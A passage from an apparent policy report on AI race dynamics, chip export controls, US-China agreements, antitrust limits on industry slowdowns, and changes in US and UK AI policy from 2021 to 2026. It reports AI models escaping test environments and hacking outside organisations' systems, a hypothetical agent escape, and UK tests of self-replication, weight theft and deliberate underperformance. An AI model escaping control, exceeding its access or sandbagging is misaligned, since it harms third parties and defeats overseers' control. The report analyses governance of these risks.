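| Countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

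The second row shows how a race can affect each pathway. A single national project would reduce misuse by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but Barnett and Scher think it would raise the risk of war and of building a system nobody controls. Someone less worried about loss of control might accept that trade-off, especially if the alternative were a similar Chinese project.

### Chip export controls

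Chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily keep from a rival, because few companies make the best ones and those companies all depend on American technology. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. It justified the rule mainly by pointing to China's military uses of computing, including for weapons of mass destruction. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had gone further than the 2021 commission by saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

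The rule depends on a score, roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At first, the rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. The department dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 296 trillion eight-bit operations per second and so scores only 2,368.

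President Trump first tightened this limit and then loosened it. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December he agreed to let China buy the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is a far better chip, scoring about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. Slowing China down was therefore not the administration's only aim. Supporters argued that the sale would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which could also help the United States win the race.

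Biden's last export controls on chips, the diffusion rule of January 2025, reached far beyond China. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, about 120 other countries faced caps, and countries such as China and Russia stayed shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened business and insulted countries in the middle group, which it hoped would become customers.

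The same concern returned in a narrower form in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A new Commerce Department rule requires data centres abroad to identify who uses their chips if they serve companies from countries including China and Russia. Sellers also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

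The US Commerce Department's new rule on selling AI chips abroad is meant to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without the usual public comment period.

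ABC News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 is still the best chip China may buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips.

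Defenders of export controls sometimes argue that the controls also reduce the danger described in the first story, because a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can spend six months on safety tests and still be ahead. This is a good argument if the leader uses the time that way, but the chip rules don't require American companies to do so. The controls also give China a reason to distrust American proposals for restraint, since a slowdown would preserve the lead that the controls created.

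### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have negotiated while tightening and evading these controls. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

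*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Since the two governments describe even the name differently, they will probably also disagree about what counts as an incident.

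The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

| Subject | Who has announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Any commitment to slow development |
| Channel for incidents | Both governments | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |
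| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview | An exact scope; he said "any military decisions" and also "major military actions" |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | A press report | The content of the guardrails |

The last item, from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), is hard to assess without a text. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global regulation of AI. Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control.

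The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and shuts down a Chinese power station. Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, as Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The government also can't give a warning unless it knows about the escape, and even the company may not know, since OpenAI learned of its agents' attack in the Hugging Face case from the victim.

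All of this reduces the risk that competition leads to accidental war, but it does little about companies that skip tests to stay ahead. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews, notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same site's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

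After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reports. He also described the lead of American companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements are consistent if accidental war is the only part of the race that worries him. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

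### Companies that want to slow down together

Competition between companies has produced more specific proposals. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that this unilateral delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because competitors keep working during the delay and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

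A shared limit would avoid this problem. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Companies need a common measure to agree on limits to training. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. The companies might agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below six until outside experts have approved its safeguards.

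Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions and can make it much more capable without improving its predictions of text. A limit on the wrong measure could therefore change how companies race without slowing them down.

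An agreement between competitors may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making almost exactly that argument if they defended an agreement by saying that racing is dangerous.

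The legal risk depends on what the companies agree:

| Agreement | Likely antitrust risk | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about incidents and attacks | Low | Small |
| Develop common safety tests | Moderate, and higher if the tests exclude newcomers | Some, if customers or governments demand the tests |
| Delay training or cap capabilities | High | Potentially large |

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In the lawsuit, which began on 18 September, chatbot subscribers allege that the four companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

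The claim looks weak if public statements are the main evidence. Competitors are allowed to hold the same opinion, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Neither point would apply to an actual agreement to cap capabilities. OpenAI's proposal came ten weeks after the lawsuit.

Regulators have given companies little guidance on whether antitrust law allows them to agree to slow down. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The commission has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes a consumer protection investigation, not one into a slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted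 for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

Their caution is well founded. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement also held back a technology, and the public breathed dirtier air as a result. AI companies with an exemption from competition law might likewise delay a cheaper product, or set safety requirements that only they could afford.

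There are safer ways to allow cooperation. In 2014 the same two American agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could issue a similar statement about AI incidents. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules, also protects some voluntary agreements from antitrust liability if the government approves and supervises them. But the act is meant to increase production, so a new statute would be a more secure legal basis for agreements to restrain it. The simplest solution is for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies then wouldn't need to make an agreement.

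### Why binding rules rarely treat racing as the hazard

No major binding AI law or treaty covered so far limits the speed of competition in order to reduce the danger it creates. Part of the reason is that racing is hard to write into law. A prosecutor can show that a company failed to report an escape, but a race involves several companies, and legislators can regulate only what each one does, such as how it tests its models.

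A testing requirement that applies to every company still weakens the race between them, even if its drafters had other dangers in mind, because no company can gain time by skipping the tests. European and Californian rules already partly do this, though companies set many of their own standards. Competitors in countries without the requirement can skip the tests, which is why opponents of regulation mention China so often. However, China requires its own companies to pass a government assessment before they release a public chatbot.

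The main practical objection to an agreement between states to limit AI development is that compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a model is a file, and a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections.

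Supporters of an agreement reply that training the most advanced AI models still takes many thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count. Barnett and Scher consider controlling these chips one of the main ways to enforce a halt, but they list how to monitor the chips as an open research question. The American plan to win the race proposes checking the location of advanced chips to catch smugglers, and inspectors could use the same checks to verify a treaty.

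Counting chips becomes less reliable as training methods improve. The reporting threshold in Biden's order had the same weakness. Any limit on computing power would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones. Verification seems feasible for the largest training runs today, but it may no longer be if an agreement takes ten years to negotiate.

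Distrust is harder to solve with technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could obstruct even these. American officials suspect that China would cheat, and Global Times has described Anthropic's proposal to slow down as a Cold War tactic. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new chip restrictions three days before a summit would test the two countries' fragile truce.

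Countries that distrust each other can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 while each still pointed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other. They could do this because both had satellites to check compliance, both already had enough weapons to deter an attack, and both believed that a nuclear war would destroy them. If chip monitoring works, it could provide similar verification for AI. But a shared belief that the race itself could destroy both countries does not yet exist, since neither the American nor the Chinese government has officially said so. As long as American leaders think the worst outcome is a Chinese victory, they have little reason to accept a limit that China might secretly break.

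## How American and British policy changed from 2021 to 2026

American leaders have not always put winning the AI race first, and British leaders have changed their minds about AI more than once. Following one country over several years helps check the comparisons so far, because its courts, agencies and constitution stay mostly the same while the dangers its leaders talk about change. Both countries changed government in this period, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025.

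### What Trump revoked and what replaced it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a short replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI. He also ordered the action plan that was published that July. The new order imposed no duties on AI companies and did not describe how AI could cause a catastrophe.

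Biden's order required developers mainly to report on their largest models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released much stronger models while the order was in force. This record is hard to reconcile with Trump's later description of the order, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A fairer criticism is that Biden also gave dozens of agencies AI tasks, which companies could reasonably expect to lead to more rules.

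The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the name of national security. He still assigned it to study cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, all of which the old institute had covered. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

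CAISI's published work followed these instructions. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This result identifies a real safety problem and also helps promote American products. OpenAI and Anthropic's agreements to let the government test their models continued. On this evidence, the renaming changed which models the government wanted to criticise more than how officials tested them.

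### The order against state laws

With few federal rules left, the administration turned its attention to state rules. Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

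The order could not repeal state laws. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation can override a state law, so the administration needed to win in court, write new rules or persuade Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Justice Department created its task force that month, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March. In late September, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was still asking for federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His request suggests that the order had not achieved its aim.

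The threat may still have had some effect. New York's legislators agreed to bring their law closer to California's, perhaps partly because they feared a federal lawsuit. But the AI industry had also lobbied for those changes, and Governor Hochul was already negotiating them.

### The White House accord

By September 2026, AI companies themselves were asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their increasingly urgent warnings "slamming into political intransigence" in Washington. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that legislators had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

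Trump's answer came on 29 September, after a lunch with technology executives. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with six executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). The text is one page long, with the signatures on another, and carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

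1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, which checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of the controls.
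4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, deadlines or role for a regulator, but it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

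Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about unintended access to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

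The accord does not quite name a pathway, under the rule that a pathway needs both a cause and a harm. It lists "biosecurity", which is a field, but doesn't describe anyone making a weapon or being killed by one. The clause on hacking comes closer because it includes a cause, a model acting on its own initiative, and a harm, the break-in to a computer, though that harm is far short of catastrophe. Even so, the accord's list of dangers is very similar to the one in Biden's order.

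| | Biden's order (2023) | The accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threats | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their developers' wishes | Evading human control through deception | Alignment, and entering systems in unintended ways |
| Who receives the test results | The Commerce Department | The company's own board |
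| Outside audit | Not required of developers | Promised |
| If a company does nothing | It breaks a legal duty | No penalty |

The accord calls for more than Biden's order did in one respect. The order called for companies to share the results of whatever tests they ran, whereas the six companies have promised to let outsiders assess their controls. But each company can choose whether to tell the government what the outsiders find.

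The four layers resemble the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an audit committee of independent directors. In finance, however, the law backs these checks. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to oversee auditors, and an executive who knowingly signs false accounts can go to prison. Auditors also compare the accounts with standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, the outside evaluator assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer that decided to check one agent transcript in 10,000, and did so, would therefore pass.

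The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the promises indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised audits it had not carried out would be taking a legal risk. But the commission would have to show that the claim misled customers in a way that mattered to them, so this power is a poor substitute for a safety rule.

### Renaming the technology

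On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress. For now, SI means whatever American law already defines as AI.

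Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

The order has no direct effect on safety, but it makes American documents harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and many of their arguments about loss of control concern such a system. A federal report on "the risks of super intelligence" could now be about hiring software that discriminates against women. Official mentions of superintelligence will rise suddenly in late 2026, mostly because of the change in terminology.

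### The bill that Cruz blocked

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory rules. According to Roll Call, the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

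The bill's 45-day period would replace a voluntary arrangement under Trump's June 2026 order, which lets developers offer the government 30 days with a model. The bill's ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is twice as long as California's. Warner said he had cut the bill down as far as possible.

He asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. His objection is weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted. The bill did not yet have a number, and senators often use such requests to make an opponent object publicly.

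Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. But he said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. In a newspaper article that day, another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before release. Senators therefore seem to disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about who should have power over it.

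### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

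Their mandate is to make sure that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and that the technology protects Americans' interests and improves their lives. They are to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They have 120 days, which end at the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

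The mandate mentions no particular danger, so the force could recommend almost anything. Its membership is a slightly better clue to what it will recommend. Intelligence and defence officials know a lot about foreign hackers, and Ferguson's commission can investigate companies. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models. Trump did not give the force any new legal powers.

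### Whether self-policing is enough

Trump defended voluntary measures when a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, replying, "Because they're outstanding people." His administration has a better argument. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". If a rival's victory is the worst outcome, as many American officials believe, a rule that slows American companies also carries a safety risk.

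Practical arguments also favor the accord. The companies could start on it the next day, while a statute takes months to pass and years to correct. They know their systems better than officials do, and they can change their standards as models change. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested beginning with self-imposed rules and some form of certification, like the international standards for quality management. Safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily have already become the basis for legal duties in Europe and California.

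Critics doubt that companies will keep promises that cost them money. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or maximise the value of their shares. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But Basu also reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", so the incentive Schatz described does not always prevail.

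Companies' record on earlier promises supports the critics. Of the 20 companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, eight failed to produce a proper one. That promise was easy to keep, and breaking it had no legal consequences. The accord's promises are harder to keep, and companies that did not sign it have promised nothing. Its signatories have said they will fix the problems their auditors find, but not that they will hold back a model until they have done so. A company under competitive pressure would most need an outside rule when deciding whether to hold back a model.

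The signatories disagree about what the accord achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Amodei's description seems more accurate, because the accord settles what companies should check but not who will inspect them.

In early October, the AI framework required by Trump's June order was still secret, and two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much influence the industry had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

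### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress can use both without the president's agreement. A committee could ask each signatory of the accord for its outside auditor's name and findings, which would give the promises some of the force they now lack.

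New laws will be harder to pass. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Any law will therefore need Republican support. Hawley's call for mandatory tests and Cruz's talks with Klobuchar suggest that some Republicans might give it, though Cruz is likely to insist in return on overriding state AI laws, a proposal the Senate rejected in 2025.

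### Britain's early warning

The British government stated its concern about uncontrolled AI well before ChatGPT was released. The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021 under Boris Johnson, was a ten-year plan mainly about investment, skills and the spread of AI through the economy. But it also said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals differ from what people want.

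The only consequence this passage gives is "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world, so it does not strictly name a pathway. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government promised to work with defence officials and researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Little visible policy followed over the next eighteen months. The government's March 2023 white paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, and proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles without any new law.

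ChatGPT and its successors quickly changed attitudes to AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. In October, ahead of the Bletchley summit, it published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*. The paper describes how AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It also describes how humans might lose control of AI, either because people hand over more and more decisions to it or because future systems actively work to reduce human control. Companies competing to build products quickly, it adds, might invest too little in safety.

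The paper covered misuse, loss of control and racing, gave a cause and a harm for each, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. No other British document of the time described the risks as fully. Sunak nevertheless said, in a speech on the same subject, that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He argued that a government could not write sensible rules for systems it did not yet understand. Instead, in November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test models, carry out research and share information. Its founding document said that it was not a regulator.

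### From safety to security

Labour won the July 2024 election. In February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

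Many people read this as a retreat from worries about uncontrolled AI and a gesture to the new American administration. Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change". Readers can check his claim against what the Institute published.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Expert-written questions on dangerous science | More demanding tests, including help with laboratory work |
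| Hacking | Challenges at school and university level | Longer tasks and simulated attacks on networks |
| Models acting alone | Short tasks for AI agents; tests of AI research skills | Tests of self-copying, escape and deliberate underperformance |
| Alignment and control | Early research | Dedicated teams and a grant fund |
| Crime | A minor subject | The new team with the Home Office |
| Bias | Some early findings on image generators | Outside the stated focus |

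The first large set of results, in May 2024, covered five models. Several answered chemistry and biology questions at about the level of someone with a doctorate. They could solve hacking problems set for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones, and agents built on the models could not plan longer tasks. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five models. Later that year the Institute and its American counterpart tested a new Claude model and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The last is relevant to self-improvement, a pathway officials hardly mentioned in public.

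Two months after the renaming, the Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself and survive without permission, such as renting computers, stealing its own weights and passing a cloud company's identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and make long-lasting copies. RepliBench concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025 the Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years.

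The UK's AI Security Institute expanded its work on loss of control after its name changed, although this is the part of its programme least like "security". Its research agenda of May 2025 covered autonomous systems, alignment and control, as well as misuse in science, hacking and crime. Control here means keeping a model safe even if its aims differ from its developer's. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for outside research.

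The stated danger moved towards misuse, while the Institute's work expanded on both misuse and loss of control. The clearest cuts were to studies of bias, which had never been a large part of the programme. Work on loss of control probably grew partly because the Institute kept many of its researchers, whose views about what mattered had not changed. Another reason is that the models improved. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another server is only useful if the model can write a working program, and by 2025 models could. Published work is an imperfect guide, because the Institute shares some results only with companies and the security services. But even if it did more work on weapons than it published, it still published research on models escaping human control.

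In November 2026, the Institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham about AI that builds its own successors. By then, the official description of the danger no longer lagged behind the research.

### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in weaker words but included no bill to carry it out. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the Institute into an independent body.

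Early in 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which they expected to take at least another year. Musicians, writers and film-makers had fought the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission. Combining the two subjects meant that a fairly narrow measure about a few companies' models had to wait for this much larger dispute.

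Ministers had defensible reasons to hesitate over legislation. Most of the AI companies concerned are American, and they were already giving the Institute access to their models. A law that annoyed them or the US government might have reduced that access, at least in the short run. Ministers also hoped that AI would raise economic growth, and in January 2025 they had accepted an adviser's plan for building data centres and attracting AI firms.

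These reasons had little to do with what ministers believed about the danger. Ministers delayed the bill while the Institute's tests showed models getting better at hacking and self-copying. Burnham's response to the directors' letter, announced in November 2026, included no bill on frontier models, and the government was still asking companies for the access that Kyle had planned to require by law.

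## Testing whether the pathway named predicts the instrument adopted

A writer can pick examples to argue that the danger officials name determines what they do about it, or that it does not. The British government heard more and more about models escaping control while its bill on frontier models became a more distant prospect, which looks like good evidence that the danger named does not determine the response. Someone who preferred the opposite conclusion could cite DNA screening. Counting many documents at once partly corrects for this selection.

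### What the large counts show

AGORA, CSET's collection of AI policy documents, is a good place to start. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how one annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 labels apply, and a second checks the work. The labels cover risks, harms, governance strategies (such as evaluation or disclosure), incentives for compliance and fields of application. When two pairs of annotators separately labelled the same 21 documents, their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For the least reliable label, it was 0.43.

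Classifying documents by hand is slow, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET to do it with a language model. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) first compared five models' results on six documents with those of six human reviewers. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

Six documents are a weak test, particularly for rare subjects. In a later set of American federal documents, only about one in 18 mentioned AI that pursues its own goals. A random sample of six from that set would include no such document about seven times in ten, so a pilot of this size can easily fail to show whether the model recognises loss of control. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its results are only indicative until a systematic validation study, still under way, is complete.

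CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an April 2026 update covered more than 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most widely covered risks were security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, interactions between several AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Neither group includes any of the pathways to catastrophe. "Security vulnerabilities" comes closest, but it mostly refers to attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them.

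The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* acknowledges that most of its documents are American, federal and in English. It also reports that its model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance, even if the document does not discuss the risk. The model applied the category "governance failure", which means rules that do not keep up with AI, so poorly that the *Map* tells readers not to rely on the category's high rank.

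*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, an older comparison by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, used far fewer documents. It extracted 314 kinds of risk from 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the relevant laws and incidents. It also sorted the risks without recording what anyone proposed to do about them.

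### From mentioning a danger to acting on it

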